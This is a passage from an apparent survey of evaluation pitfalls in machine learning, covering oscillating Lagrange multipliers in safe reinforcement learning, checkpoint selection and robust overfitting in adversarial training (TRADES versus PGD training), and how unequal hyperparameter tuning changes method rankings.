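$$\frac{dx}{dt} = -a\,(\lambda - \lambda^*), \qquad \frac{d\lambda}{dt} = \eta\,x \qquad\Rightarrow\qquad \frac{d^2x}{dt^2} = -a\eta\,x.$$

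Here $a$ measures how quickly the policy responds to the multiplier. The last equation is that of a frictionless pendulum, so the cost swings above and below the limit with a period of $2\pi/\sqrt{a\eta}$ and never settles. When the cost peaks, the multiplier has just reached the right value, but it keeps rising because the cost is still over the limit. When the cost returns to the limit, the multiplier is at its highest, so the policy becomes too cautious.

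Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, treat this as a problem in control engineering. The usual update is integral control, which responds only to the accumulated error. They add a proportional term, which responds to the current error, and a derivative term, which responds to how fast the error is changing:

$$\lambda = K_P\,x + K_I \int x\,dt + K_D\,\frac{dx}{dt}.$$

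With the proportional term alone added, the pendulum equation becomes

$$\frac{d^2x}{dt^2} + aK_P\,\frac{dx}{dt} + aK_I\,x = 0.$$

The middle term acts like friction and shrinks the swings. The derivative term can raise the multiplier when the cost is rising but still below the limit. Real training curves are less regular because training has noise and delays, and the multiplier can't fall below zero.

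These swings can make the result of a comparison depend on when training stops. Suppose that a baseline's cost rises and falls between 10 and 40 every 4 million steps, while a new method's cost stays at 24. If the researcher stops both after 8 million steps, when the baseline's cost is 40, the baseline breaks the limit and the new method wins. If the researcher stops both after 10 million steps, the baseline's cost is 10 and both methods pass, so the ranking depends on reward. The baseline hasn't made any lasting improvement in those 2 million steps. Averaging over seeds can hide the problem, because runs that swing at different times may average out to a flat line near 25 even though each one regularly breaks the limit.

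Benchmark results also show that PPO-Lagrangian swings widely. In Ji and colleagues' comparison, it spent more of its training both far above and far below the limit than CPO (constrained policy optimisation), which recalculates its penalty at every update and so has no accumulated multiplier. A version of PPO-Lagrangian with Stooke and colleagues' controller had similar rewards and was far above the limit less often. OmniSafe also found smaller extremes with the controller in runs of 10 million steps on four tasks. Its plots omit outliers beyond three standard deviations, so they understate the worst episodes.

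Other researchers are less convinced that the controller solves the problem. *Saute RL* (2022) found no significant difference between it and TRPO-Lagrangian, even after considerable tuning. On a driving task, the controller had a lower average cost during training (13.7 against 16.7), but its worst 1% of episodes had costs of at least 83, compared with at least 64 for TRPO-Lagrangian. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that both kinds of multiplier still oscillate and lag, and proposes a different controller that reduces safety violations by up to 74%. *How Does the Lagrangian Guide Safe Reinforcement Learning through Diffusion Models?* (2026) reports that the multipliers in off-policy methods also oscillate frequently, which leads the agent back to policies with high reward and high risk.

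### Final cost and cost during training

When an agent learns on a physical robot, accidents during training matter as well as the final cost, and the two measures can rank methods differently.

In the main results of CRAX, Tomilin and colleagues compare seven safe methods and ordinary PPO on 24 combinations of task and difficulty, with ten seeds each. They call a final policy safe if its cost is below 25, and the safe policy with the highest reward wins that combination. P3O, which raises a penalty on cost while the agent is over the limit, won eight of the 24. FOCOPS won six, PPO-Lagrangian won two, and PPO-PID, the version with Stooke and colleagues' controller, won one. PPO-Lagrangian stayed within the limit most often, in 23 of the 24 cases, compared with 19 for PPO-PID and 17 for P3O.

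For four of the methods on the easiest level, they also measured speed of learning and violations along the way. With $R(t)$ and $C(t)$ as the reward and cost per episode after $t$ steps, and $R^\star$ as the best final reward of any constrained method on the task, the two measures are

$$\text{efficiency} = \frac{1}{R^\star (T_1 - T_0)}\int_{T_0}^{T_1} R(t)\,dt, \qquad \text{violation} = \frac{1}{d\,(T_1 - T_0)}\int_{T_0}^{T_1} \max\big(C(t) - d,\ 0\big)\,dt.$$

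An efficiency near 1 means the method reached a high reward early. A violation of 0.5 means that, averaged over training, the cost exceeded the limit by 50%.

P3O had the highest average efficiency, at 0.59, followed by PPO-Lagrangian at 0.51 and PPO-PID at 0.48. But P3O had the most violations on seven of the eight tasks, and on the humanoid speed-limit task it exceeded the limit by an average of more than the limit itself. P3O would therefore be a poor choice for learning on a physical robot, even though it had the most wins. FOCOPS learned fastest on three tasks and barely learned on three others.

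PPO-PID broke the cost limit less than PPO-Lagrangian during training on every task where either broke it, yet PPO-Lagrangian passed more of the final tests. One reason is that PPO-PID's controller keeps the cost close to the limit, where a small error counts as a failure. PPO-PID failed five tests, each by no more than 1.5 over the limit of 25. On the middle level of a navigation task, it failed with a cost of 25.3 and a reward of 25.6, while PPO-Lagrangian passed with a cost of 7.3 and a reward of 16.7. Under a slightly looser test, PPO-PID would have passed that task with the higher reward.

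Both measures also depend on the length of the run. If a method's reward rises in a straight line for 100 million steps and then stays at $R^\star$, its efficiency is 0.9 over 500 million steps but 0.75 over 200 million. Early violations likewise count for less in a longer run. Ray and colleagues recommend the cost rate, a related measure equal to the total cost accumulated during training divided by the number of steps. They acknowledge that it is imperfect for comparing runs of very unequal length.

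Suppose each episode lasts 1,000 steps, and an agent's cost is 100 per episode for the first million steps and 20 per episode after that.

| Length of run | Average cost per episode | Total cost |
|---|---|---|
| 2 million steps | 60 | 120,000 |
| 10 million steps | 28 | 280,000 |
| 20 million steps | 24 | 480,000 |

The longest run meets the limit of 25 on average, but it includes all the same early accidents as the shortest run and has four times its total cost. Extending a baseline's run is therefore fair when comparing final policies, but it changes the result when comparing how much harm training causes.

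In Ray and colleagues' results, the two kinds of cost rank TRPO-Lagrangian and PPO-Lagrangian in opposite orders. Across 18 tasks, TRPO-Lagrangian finished with a higher reward and exceeded the limit by slightly less. However, its cost rate over all of training was higher, at 26.5% of ordinary PPO's rate, compared with 24.5% for PPO-Lagrangian. With three seeds per task, differences this small may be due to luck.

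### Whether longer training changes the ranking

The direct test is to train the same methods for longer, with the same settings, and see whether their ranking changes. CRAX comes close to this test, because Tomilin and colleagues ran their standard settings for 300 million steps in one tuning experiment and 500 million in another. The learning rate is constant, so the shorter runs did not miss a final phase of smaller updates. The table gives the rewards on two of the three tasks, with the ten-seed results from the main evaluation for comparison.

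| Task and method | 300 million steps, 3 seeds | 500 million steps, 3 seeds | 500 million steps, 10 seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block pushing: PPO-Lagrangian | 25.3 | 32.1 | 26.6 |
| Block pushing: PPO-PID | 31.4 | 20.8 | 17.2 |
| Block pushing: P3O | 34.0 | 47.9 | 47.7 |
| Block pushing: FOCOPS | 50.3 | 52.8 | 64.3 |
| Robot arm: PPO-Lagrangian | 38.0 | 56.8 | 100.2 |
| Robot arm: PPO-PID | 48.8 | 67.9 | 89.4 |
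| Robot arm: P3O | 28.9 | 31.4 | 98.6 |
| Robot arm: FOCOPS | 112.9 | 120.7 | 149.4 |

FOCOPS has the highest reward in every column and also led at both training lengths on the third task. The lower rankings are less stable. On block pushing, PPO-PID was ahead of PPO-Lagrangian after 300 million steps but behind it after 500 million. On the robot arm, P3O would have looked clearly unsafe at 300 million steps, with a cost of 32.2, but by 500 million its cost had fallen to 25.4, almost at the limit.

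These changes are hard to attribute to training length. At 500 million steps, P3O's reward on the robot arm was 31.4 with three seeds and 98.6 with ten, a far larger difference than any change between the two lengths. A convincing test would need at least ten seeds at each length and a wider range than 300 to 500 million steps, since the published budgets differ by much more than that.

Comparing results across benchmarks covers a wider range of training lengths. In OmniSafe's runs of 10 million steps, P3O gets slightly lower rewards than PPO-Lagrangian and has fewer large violations. In CRAX, with 50 times as many steps, P3O learns the fastest of the four methods and breaks the limit most. Training length may be part of the reason, but the benchmarks also differ in tasks, settings and code.

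Lagrangian methods repeatedly rank as the safest but not the highest in reward. Ray and colleagues found that they mostly kept the cost limit, while CPO broke it on nearly every task but earned much more reward. *GUARD* (2023), another benchmark, rates Lagrangian methods as the safest overall and finds that methods based on CPO keep more of the reward. CRAX did not test CPO, but PPO-Lagrangian was again the most reliable at keeping the limit and won few tasks on reward. A new method that claims to be safer than PPO-Lagrangian at the end of training is therefore being compared with a baseline that usually keeps the limit, provided that the baseline has trained long enough for its multiplier to settle.

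## Stopping rules and the choice of checkpoint

Equal training lengths don't guarantee a fair comparison, because researchers also have to choose which checkpoint of each run to report. The choice matters most when performance gets worse late in training. In one adversarial training run on a standard image benchmark, the best and last checkpoints differed by 8 percentage points, almost as much as the gain claimed for a leading new method over the old one.

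### Four stopping rules

Suppose a run lasts $E$ epochs and saves a checkpoint after each. Let $v_e$ and $u_e$ be the errors on validation and test data, respectively, after epoch $e$. Researchers mostly use one of four rules.

| Rule | Reported error |
|---|---|
| Fixed length | $u_N$, for a number of epochs $N$ chosen in advance |
| Last checkpoint | $u_E$, after training has converged |
| Best on validation data | $u_{\hat e}$, where $\hat e$ is the epoch with the lowest $v_e$ |
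| Best on test data | $\min_e u_e$ |

The same choice arises in safe reinforcement learning and in language-model fine-tuning, where it usually concerns the number of epochs.

A short, fixed training length favors methods that learn quickly. The comparison is misleading when the length suits one method better than the other. A fixed length can also hide that someone tried several lengths and kept the one that worked best.

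Reporting the last checkpoint favors methods that stay good through the end of training. It understates how well a method that peaks early can perform, because a user could save the earlier checkpoint. If the measure swings up and down, as cost does under PPO-Lagrangian, the result also depends on where in the swing the run ended.

Choosing the checkpoint on validation data gives the result closest to what a careful user would get. It favors methods whose performance peaks high, even if only briefly. It misleads when the validation set is too small to tell checkpoints apart, or when the validation measure differs from the one the paper reports.

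Choosing a run's checkpoint by its test error can't give a higher test error than any other rule applied to the same run. Using this rule for only one method therefore favours that method, especially if its learning curve fluctuates a lot.

A researcher can apply the validation rule after a complete run, or can also use it to end the run. In patience-based early stopping, training ends once the validation score has failed to improve for a set number of epochs. Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026), in *Don't stop me now*, compared the two procedures for ordinary classifiers on 26 tabular datasets and two image datasets. They measured how far the chosen checkpoint's test score $m$ fell short of the best test score $m^\star$ in the whole run:

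$$\Delta = \frac{m^\star - m}{m^\star}.$$

No validation measure gave the smallest gap in every case. When runs were completed, choosing the checkpoint by the reported measure (accuracy, for example) often worked as well as choosing it by a validation loss, or better. Using the reported measure to decide when to stop the run could leave larger gaps, possibly because accuracy moves in small jumps and can stay level for many epochs while the loss is still falling.

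Many adversarial training schedules cut the learning rate sharply at a fixed epoch, and the best checkpoint tends to come just after the cut. If robust accuracy stalls for 20 epochs before the cut, a patience rule that stops training after 20 epochs without improvement ends the run before it reaches the best checkpoint.

### Robust overfitting

The test performance of ordinary image classifiers usually improves or levels off as training continues, so the last checkpoint is normally close to the best. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020) found in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning* that this pattern does not hold for adversarial training.

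They used the standard attack, projected gradient descent (PGD), both to train and to test their classifiers. PGD starts from a small random change $\delta$ to the image and repeats the step

$$\delta \leftarrow \mathrm{clip}\big(\delta + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\,\nabla_x \mathcal{L}(f_\theta(x+\delta),\,y),\; -\epsilon,\; \epsilon\big),$$

which shifts every pixel value by $\alpha$ in the direction that increases the classifier's error and then trims the total change to the permitted size. Their attack took ten steps of 2/255 within a limit of 8/255. The main experiments used CIFAR-10, a set of 50,000 training images and 10,000 test images, each 32 by 32 pixels, in ten classes. Training lasted 200 epochs, with the learning rate cut to a tenth at epoch 100 and again at epoch 150.

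Shortly after the first cut in the learning rate, the robust error (100% minus the robust accuracy) fell to 43.2%. It then rose, averaging 51.4% over the last five epochs, while the error on attacked training images kept falling. Rice and colleagues call this robust overfitting. The error on unaltered test images was slightly lower at the end than at the best checkpoint (13.4% compared with 13.9%), so anyone who monitored only ordinary accuracy would have missed the problem.

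The same thing happened on other datasets:

| Dataset | Attack limit | Best robust error | Final robust error |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN (house numbers) | 8/255 | 39.0% | 45.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 43.2% | 51.4% |
| CIFAR-100 (100 classes) | 8/255 | 71.9% | 78.6% |
| ImageNet (large photographs) | 4/255 | 62.7% | 85.5% |

The ImageNet result is the least precise. Rice and colleagues continued training a published model whose earlier schedule they could not fully reconstruct, and its final error varied from epoch to epoch with a standard deviation of about 9 points.

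### The comparison with TRADES

Robust overfitting mattered for the field because it cast doubt on a celebrated result. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (2019) had introduced TRADES, a variant of adversarial training with the objective

$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}\Big[\mathrm{CE}\big(f_\theta(x),\,y\big) + \beta \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} \mathrm{KL}\big(f_\theta(x)\,\|\,f_\theta(x+\delta)\big)\Big].$$

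The first term, the cross-entropy, measures the classifier's error on the original image. The second, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much the predicted probabilities change when an attacker alters the image. A larger $\beta$ gives robustness more weight relative to ordinary accuracy. With $\beta = 6$, TRADES had a robust error of 43.4% on CIFAR-10, 9.6 points lower than the 53.0% of an earlier PGD-trained model.

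Rice and colleagues tested their PGD-trained classifier with the same attack as the TRADES paper. The classifier's error at its best checkpoint was 42.3%, slightly lower than the error reported for TRADES. They describe the two networks as identical, with 28 layers, but the TRADES paper gives 34. The extra layers would probably have helped TRADES, so they probably don't explain its higher error.

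They also ran TRADES themselves from its public code. Its error was 44.1% at the best checkpoint and 50.6% at the end, so TRADES overfits too. Their own version of the attack was a little stronger and raised the best scores to 45.0% for TRADES and 43.2% for PGD training. On that version, the winner depends on the stopping rule:

| Method | Best checkpoint | End of training |
|---|---|---|
| PGD training | 43.2% | 51.4% |
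| TRADES | 45.0% | 50.6% |

PGD training beats TRADES by 1.8 points when each method uses its best checkpoint, but TRADES leads by 0.8 points when each uses its last. Comparing the best checkpoint of TRADES with the last checkpoint of PGD training would put TRADES ahead by 6.4 points, at least 5.6 of which would come from the mismatch in checkpoints.

The original comparison seems to have had this imbalance. The TRADES paper gives a training length of 100 epochs, but Rice and colleagues found that its public code stops after 76, one epoch after the learning rate drops. When they ran all 100 epochs, the checkpoint just after the drop was the best. Stopping at 76 epochs therefore acted as early stopping, which the paper's description did not mention. The standard recipe for PGD training ran for 200 epochs without early stopping.

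Training for a well-chosen fixed number of epochs can avoid overfitting without any validation data. Rice and colleagues showed this with a form of adversarial training that needs less compute because it uses a single attack step. A 50-epoch run, with a learning rate that rises and then falls to zero, ended at 53.2% robust error, about the same as the best checkpoint of a 200-epoch run (53.7%). The classifier was undertrained with too few epochs and overfitted with too many. Finding the right number requires earlier runs, which belong in the tuning budget.

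### Choosing on test data or validation data

Rice and colleagues first chose their best checkpoints by test error, so those scores are somewhat too good. To see how much this mattered, they held out 1,000 training images for validation and trained a smaller network, ResNet-18. The checkpoint with the best validation score had a test error of 46.9%, and the one with the best test score had 46.7%. That is a gap of 0.4% on Apicella and colleagues' measure, compared with about 14% for the last checkpoint of the larger network.

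Choosing the checkpoint on test data therefore explains very little of the 8-point improvement, at least on CIFAR-10. A validation set of 1,000 images estimates each checkpoint's error with a standard error of about 1.6 points, which is too imprecise to rank neighbouring checkpoints but good enough to detect a rise of 8 points.

The choice of stopping rule matters more when the curve is erratic. In another experiment, Rice and colleagues added 500,000 images labelled by a classifier to the training data. Even after training had converged, the robust error varied by almost 10 points between epochs. It averaged 47.1% at the end, but one checkpoint had 40.2%. With 10,000 test images, sampling error is only about half a point, so that checkpoint really was more robust. But if a paper reported this method at its best epoch and a similarly erratic baseline at its final average, the stopping rule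 alone could produce a gap of nearly 7 points.

### Weight decay and other differences

Early stopping could not fully explain why PGD training tied with TRADES. Pang, Yang and colleagues (2020) pointed out in *Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training* that TRADES had also stopped early, so stopping PGD training early should not have removed any advantage TRADES gained from its objective. They also noted that Rice and colleagues' PGD-trained classifier was more robust than the original one even without early stopping.

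They compared the code and found several other differences. The most important was weight decay, which shrinks all the weights slightly at every gradient step to discourage overfitting. TRADES used 0.0002 and Rice and colleagues used 0.0005. The two also differed in how they started the attack during training and handled batch normalisation, which rescales the signals inside the network.

Pang and colleagues collected the settings used by 21 adversarial training methods for CIFAR-10. Training lengths ranged from 30 to 300 epochs, batch sizes from 32 to 256, and weight decay from 0.0001 to 0.0005. Only TRADES and the method from Rice and colleagues used early stopping. The methods also differ in computation per epoch, since the 30-epoch method uses a single attack step, while PGD training typically uses seven to ten.

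To measure the effect of weight decay, they trained the same network, a 34-layer Wide ResNet, for 110 epochs and reported the checkpoint with the best accuracy under a ten-step PGD attack. They also measured the checkpoint's accuracy under AutoAttack, a combination of four attacks that has become the standard evaluation.

| Method | Weight decay | Ordinary accuracy | Under PGD | Under AutoAttack |
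|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD training | 0.0001 | 85.9% | 49.5% | 46.4% |
| PGD training | 0.0002 | 86.1% | 52.1% | 48.7% |
| TRADES | 0.0002 | 84.5% | 54.6% | 50.9% |
| PGD training | 0.0005 | 86.1% | 56.6% | 52.2% |
| TRADES | 0.0005 | 84.0% | 57.4% | 53.8% |

Changing only the weight decay changed PGD-trained classifiers' accuracy under attack by more than 7 points, but barely affected their ordinary accuracy. Every classifier in the table already used early stopping, so the effect of weight decay is additional.

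A network with low weight decay learns faster and starts to overfit sooner. To test whether better timing would make up for low weight decay, Pang and colleagues moved the learning-rate cuts earlier, to epochs 40 and 45, just before overfitting began. These networks matched the ordinary accuracy of those trained with a weight decay of 0.0005 but were still less robust.

When both methods use the same weight decay, TRADES leads PGD training under AutoAttack by 2.2 points at the lower value and 1.6 at the higher. Five TRADES runs with different seeds had a standard deviation of only 0.1 points, so variation between seeds is unlikely to explain these gaps. When PGD training uses the higher weight decay and TRADES the lower, PGD training leads by 1.3 points. Rice and colleagues' comparison with the published TRADES score had this mismatch, which hid the advantage TRADES still had.

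TRADES leads in robust accuracy, but its ordinary accuracy is about 2 points lower. In the original TRADES experiments, lowering $\beta$ from 6 to 1 raised ordinary accuracy from 84.9% to 88.6% and lowered robust accuracy from 56.6% to 49.1%. A comparison at equal ordinary accuracy would show whether TRADES improves the trade-off between the two or only reaches a different point on the same trade-off.

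Pang and colleagues also retrained TRADES with a weight decay of 0.0005. On a larger network, it scored 54.4% under AutoAttack, beating the previous record of 53.7% among methods without extra training data. In a test with a nearly identical attack limit (0.031), their retrained TRADES scored 54.3%, which was 2.4 points above their own run with the original weight decay but only 1.2 points above the classifier that the TRADES researchers had released. Some of the apparent gain from weight decay may therefore reflect a rerun that fell short of the original.

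### How much of the gain was real

Published results give a rough breakdown of the 9.6 points that TRADES originally gained. The PGD-trained baseline in the TRADES paper had a robust accuracy of 47.0%. Pang and colleagues' early-stopped version, with the same weight decay of 0.0002, had 52.1%. Raising weight decay to 0.0005 brought it to 56.6%, the same as the original TRADES score. Switching to the TRADES objective then added 0.8 points, or 1.6 under AutoAttack.

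On this account, about 5 points came from early stopping together with smaller differences in the code, about 4.5 from weight decay, and 1 or 2 from the new objective. The attacks differed slightly, and a different order of steps would change the shares somewhat. Still, the baseline could have achieved most of the original gain without changing its objective.

Rice and colleagues therefore had strong evidence that robust overfitting is common and that reporting PGD training at its last checkpoint had seriously understated its performance. Their broader claim, that early stopping could match the gains of virtually all recent methods, went further than the evidence. Their closest comparison was with one method, TRADES, on one dataset, and their baseline also used a better weight decay setting. When both methods used the same settings, TRADES was still slightly more robust.

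Pang and colleagues worked on CIFAR-10 and warn that the best settings may differ elsewhere. They also developed their recommended settings mainly on PGD training and then applied them to TRADES, so a separate search for TRADES might have found better ones.

### When there is enough training data

A common explanation for robust overfitting is that 50,000 images are too few to learn robust classification. Wang, Pang and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training* by adding images generated by a diffusion model. They trained a 28-layer Wide ResNet with the TRADES objective for 400 epochs. Each epoch contained 50,000 images regardless of how many had been generated, so adding data did not lengthen training. They held out 1,024 of the original images to choose the best checkpoint.

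| Generated images | Best epoch | AutoAttack accuracy, best checkpoint | AutoAttack accuracy, last checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91 | 54.4% | 45.3% |
| 50,000 | 171 | 55.7% | 48.9% |
| 100,000 | 274 | 58.9% | 53.4% |
| 200,000 | 365 | 59.9% | 59.1% |
| 500,000 | 395 | 62.8% | 62.8% |
| 20 million | 399 | 64.3% | 64.2% |

As the data increased, the best checkpoint moved towards the end of the run, and by 500,000 images the two rules gave the same result. Using more images than that helped only a little at this training length.

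With plenty of data, stopping early can be harmful. In a second experiment with 20 million generated images, Wang and colleagues varied the length of the run. The best and last checkpoints differed by at most 0.3 points at every length from 400 to 2,400 epochs. However, the longest run ended at 67.3%, compared with 63.8% for the shortest. Without generated images, doubling the run from 400 to 800 epochs brought no improvement, and the last checkpoint was 8.6 to 9.7 points worse than the best.

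A baseline with little data needs early stopping, while one with a lot of data needs a long run. A comparison that trains both methods for 400 epochs on 20 million generated images would have no stopping problem, but both methods might be undertrained.

Wang and colleagues' main comparison is well matched on training length. Their largest network reached 70.7% robust accuracy, compared with 66.1% for the previous record holder. Both had the same architecture and trained for 2,000 epochs with a batch size of 1,024, and the older method had twice as many generated images. The wider ranking is less even, because the CIFAR-10 results they list for earlier methods come from runs of 110 to 2,000 epochs.

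### Benchmarks and practice in 2025 and 2026

RobustBench, the main public ranking of robust image classifiers, standardises the test. *VanillaBench* (2026) counted 98 models in the ranking's main CIFAR-10 category, published between 2018 and 2024 and all scored with AutoAttack. The ranking lists each model's ordinary and robust accuracy, its architecture, its place and year of publication, and whether training used extra data. It does not list the training length, the stopping rule or the weight decay, so a higher position is good evidence that a classifier is more robust but weak evidence that its training method is better.

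Several recent papers choose checkpoints by their performance on attacked validation data, as Rice and colleagues recommended. *Does simple trump complex?* (2025) attacks the validation images after every epoch and uses the results to decide when to stop training early. *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* (2026) tests robustness with specially selected training examples. It picks the checkpoint with the best robust validation accuracy and does not use its own new measures to choose, so the selection does not favour the measures it evaluates.

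Robust overfitting still occurs under standard conditions, but its size depends on the strength of the attack. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) found less of it on CIFAR-10 with an attack limit of 2/255 than with larger limits. The 8-point difference in the original experiments is therefore a poor estimate of how much the stopping rule matters for weaker attacks.

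Some papers now report both the best and the last checkpoint, which helps show what a method improves. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) does this for BETA, a method that changes the search for adversarial images during training. With checkpoints chosen on validation data, BETA is about as robust as its baselines. At the last checkpoint it is clearly more robust, because it avoids robust overfitting. BETA would therefore help someone who can't monitor robustness during training, but it adds little robustness for anyone who already stops early.

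The two checkpoints can also reverse a ranking. Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *When Muon Optimizer Meets Adversarial Training*, compared stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the usual optimiser for adversarial training, with Muon, a newer one that balances each weight update across directions. On a small network, each trained for 100 epochs:

| Optimiser | Robust accuracy, best | Ordinary accuracy, best | Robust accuracy, last | Ordinary accuracy, last |
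|---|---|---|---|---|
| SGD | 45.8% | 78.6% | 41.7% | 82.4% |
| Muon | 43.9% | 78.0% | 43.7% | 85.7% |

SGD is 2 points more robust at the best checkpoint but 2 points less robust at the last. Yan and colleagues chose the best checkpoint by robust accuracy on a small validation subset and acknowledge that this may have biased the selection.

Their results also show that selecting on robustness alone can sacrifice ordinary accuracy. Muon's last checkpoint is only 0.2 points less robust than its most robust one, but its ordinary accuracy is 7.7 points higher. Most users would prefer the last checkpoint, although the selection rule excludes it. A rule that picked the most accurate checkpoint within, say, half a point of the best robust accuracy would have kept it.

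Weak baselines may also persist in newer comparisons. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) proposes an add-on for adversarially trained networks and compares it with other add-ons on CIFAR-10. With the 34-layer Wide ResNet, two of the other add-ons score between 48.1% and 50.2% under the hardest attack in the table. Pang and colleagues' plain PGD training, with early stopping and a weight decay of 0.0005, scored 52.2% on the same type of network six years earlier. If both sets of results used the usual attack limit of 8/255, a new defence could beat those two add-ons and still be less robust than a well-trained baseline with no add-on.

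## Unequal hyperparameter tuning

The weight decay that favoured PGD training over TRADES was a single unequal setting. Most methods have a dozen or more settings to tune, and "equal tuning" can mean several things. Researchers can run every method at the same values (equal settings), try the same number of values for each (equal trials), or search until no method has much to gain from more tuning (equally good settings). Equal settings take the least work and are the easiest to describe in a paper, but they don't give equally good settings, because a value that suits one method may make another perform very badly.

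Let $q_M(h)$ be the average reward that method $M$ earns with setting $h$, and let $q_M^*$ be its highest reward at any setting that keeps the cost limit. The shortfall $r_M(h) = q_M^* - q_M(h)$ measures how badly tuned the method is. The observed gap between methods A and B is then

$$q_A(h_A) - q_B(h_B) = \big(q_A^* - q_B^*\big) - \big(r_A(h_A) - r_B(h_B)\big).$$

The first bracket compares the methods at their best, and the second is zero only if both methods are equally far from their best. Setting $h_A = h_B$ does not ensure this. Nobody can try every setting, so in practice $q_M^*$ is the best result a search has found.

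### The same settings for every method

Tomilin and colleagues took the standard settings for their CRAX benchmark from Brax, a simulator whose defaults suit robots that run without a cost limit. They then changed one setting at a time on the easiest level of three tasks, training each version for 300 million steps with three seeds. The table gives the rewards on the block-pushing task. The entropy bonus rewards a policy for varying its actions, which encourages exploration.

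| Setting | PPO-Lagrangian | PPO-PID | P3O | FOCOPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 25.3 | 31.4 | 34.0 | 50.3 |
| Learning rate 0.0001 (standard 0.0005) | 10.1 | 8.5 | 20.9 | 49.8 |
| Learning rate 0.001 | 51.4 | 58.4 | 60.2 | 47.7 |
| Entropy bonus 0 (standard 0.005) | 4.7 | 4.0 | 9.8 | 53.5 |
| Entropy bonus 0.02 | 70.1 | 69.7 | 74.5 | 29.3 |
| Clipping range 0.1 (standard 0.3) | 81.2 | 81.4 | 82.1 | none |

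In each of the first five rows, all four methods have the same learning rate and entropy bonus. FOCOPS is far ahead in three of those rows and last in the other two. A researcher could truthfully report that every method had the same settings and conclude that FOCOPS is the best or the worst of the four, depending on the row chosen. The problem would not be visible in the costs, which all lie between 21.1 and 26.4, close to the limit of 25.

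The clipping range can't be set equally for every method, because FOCOPS doesn't clip its updates. The smaller range, which more than tripled PPO-Lagrangian's reward, also lifted PPO-PID and P3O well above FOCOPS. Three seeds are few for a task on which scores vary this much, but luck is an unlikely explanation because the jump appeared in all three methods and a range of 0.2 already produced rewards between 67 and 75.

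With standard settings, FOCOPS leads PPO-Lagrangian by 25.0 in reward. When each method uses its best settings from this sweep that stayed within the cost limit, FOCOPS trails by 30.9, because tuning raised PPO-Lagrangian's reward by 55.9 and did not improve FOCOPS's. With a clipping range of 0.1, PPO-PID finished with a cost of 25.1 and P3O with 25.9, so both would count as unsafe under the benchmark's rule. PPO-PID stayed within the limit with a range of 0.2, where it earned 75.3.

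### What FOCOPS gained from its own search

Tuning the clipping range of three methods without tuning FOCOPS would be unfair. Tomilin and colleagues ran a second sweep, for 500 million steps, over the settings specific to each method. For FOCOPS, the most important setting was a coefficient that penalises the new policy for departing from the old one. On block pushing, FOCOPS earned 36.0 with a coefficient of 5, 52.8 with the standard 1.5, and 71.2 with 0.5. So FOCOPS also did worse at its standard setting than it could have, though its shortfall was smaller than that of the other methods. Its best result was still about 10 points below what the other methods earned with a smaller clipping range and 200 million fewer steps.

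PPO-Lagrangian and FOCOPS each received 12 alternative settings over the two sweeps, but one may still have been tuned better than the other. The best clipping range and the best FOCOPS coefficient were both the lowest values tried, so lower values might have done better. The sweeps also changed one setting at a time, so nobody tested a small clipping range together with a large entropy bonus.

Omi and colleagues checked whether their search ranges were wide enough. They compared how often the best tenth of trials and all trials had at least one setting within 5% of the edge of its range. If the best trials cluster at the edges, the ranges are too narrow. The median difference was only 0.1 percentage points, so the ranges were probably wide enough. CRAX tried only three values per setting, too few for this test.

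On the other two tasks in the CRAX sweep, tuning brought PPO-Lagrangian level with FOCOPS. These are rewards after 300 million steps, with the best setting chosen from those that kept the cost limit:

| Task | PPO-Lagrangian, standard | PPO-Lagrangian, best | FOCOPS, standard | FOCOPS, best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation | 33.9 | 37.2 | 36.8 | 37.4 |
| Robot arm | 38.0 | 117.3 | 112.9 | 116.8 |
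| Block pushing | 25.3 | 81.2 | 50.3 | 50.3 |

A 75-point lead on the robot arm task disappeared. FOCOPS scored 131.0 on that task in the second sweep, but it trained for 500 million steps. PPO-Lagrangian never ran for that long with its better settings, so comparing its score of 117.3 with 131.0 would mix differences in tuning and training length.

The main CRAX rankings use the standard settings, including the clipping range of 0.3. Three of FOCOPS's six wins in those rankings came on block pushing, one at each difficulty level. On the hardest level it earned 40.8, compared with 5.8 for PPO-Lagrangian. The sweeps covered only the easiest level, so it's unclear whether better settings would overturn all three wins. Still, the ranking on this task is only weak evidence that FOCOPS is the better method. Readers can see this only because Tomilin and colleagues published the sweeps alongside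 the ranking.

### When tuning changes safety

In these sweeps, tuning mostly changed the reward. PPO-Lagrangian, PPO-PID and FOCOPS adjust their penalties during training, which pulls the cost back towards the limit whatever the learning rate.

Other methods lack that protection, so their results can change with the hyperparameters. On the robot arm, P3O had a cost of 32.2 after 300 million steps. Changing the clipping range to 0.1 lowered the cost to 22.1, while changing the learning rate to 0.0001 raised it to 49.8.

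PPO-Sauté, which shows the agent how much of its safety budget remains, is more sensitive still. Its budget discount setting determines how the remaining budget changes over time. At 0.95, the cost was between 84 and 102 on all three tasks. At 0.999, the cost fell to between 0.2 and 11.4, but the reward was negative on two of the tasks. A paper that used PPO-Sauté as its baseline could make it look dangerous or useless by changing this one setting.

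### Fixed and adaptive multipliers

The cost limit also affects which method wins. Spoor and colleagues compared three ways to set the Lagrange multiplier in PPO: a fixed value, the standard update that adds up past violations, and the controller from Stooke and colleagues. They ran each at two cost limits on eight tasks, with ten seeds. The table lists the method that earned the most reward among those whose average cost stayed within the limit.

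| Task | Stricter limit | Looser limit |
|---|---|---|
| Circle | Fixed | Controller |
| Goal | Standard | None kept the limit |
| Button | Standard | Controller |
| Push | Standard | Controller |
| Hopper | Standard | Controller |
| Walker | Standard | Standard |
| Cheetah | Controller | Fixed |
| Ant | Controller | Standard |

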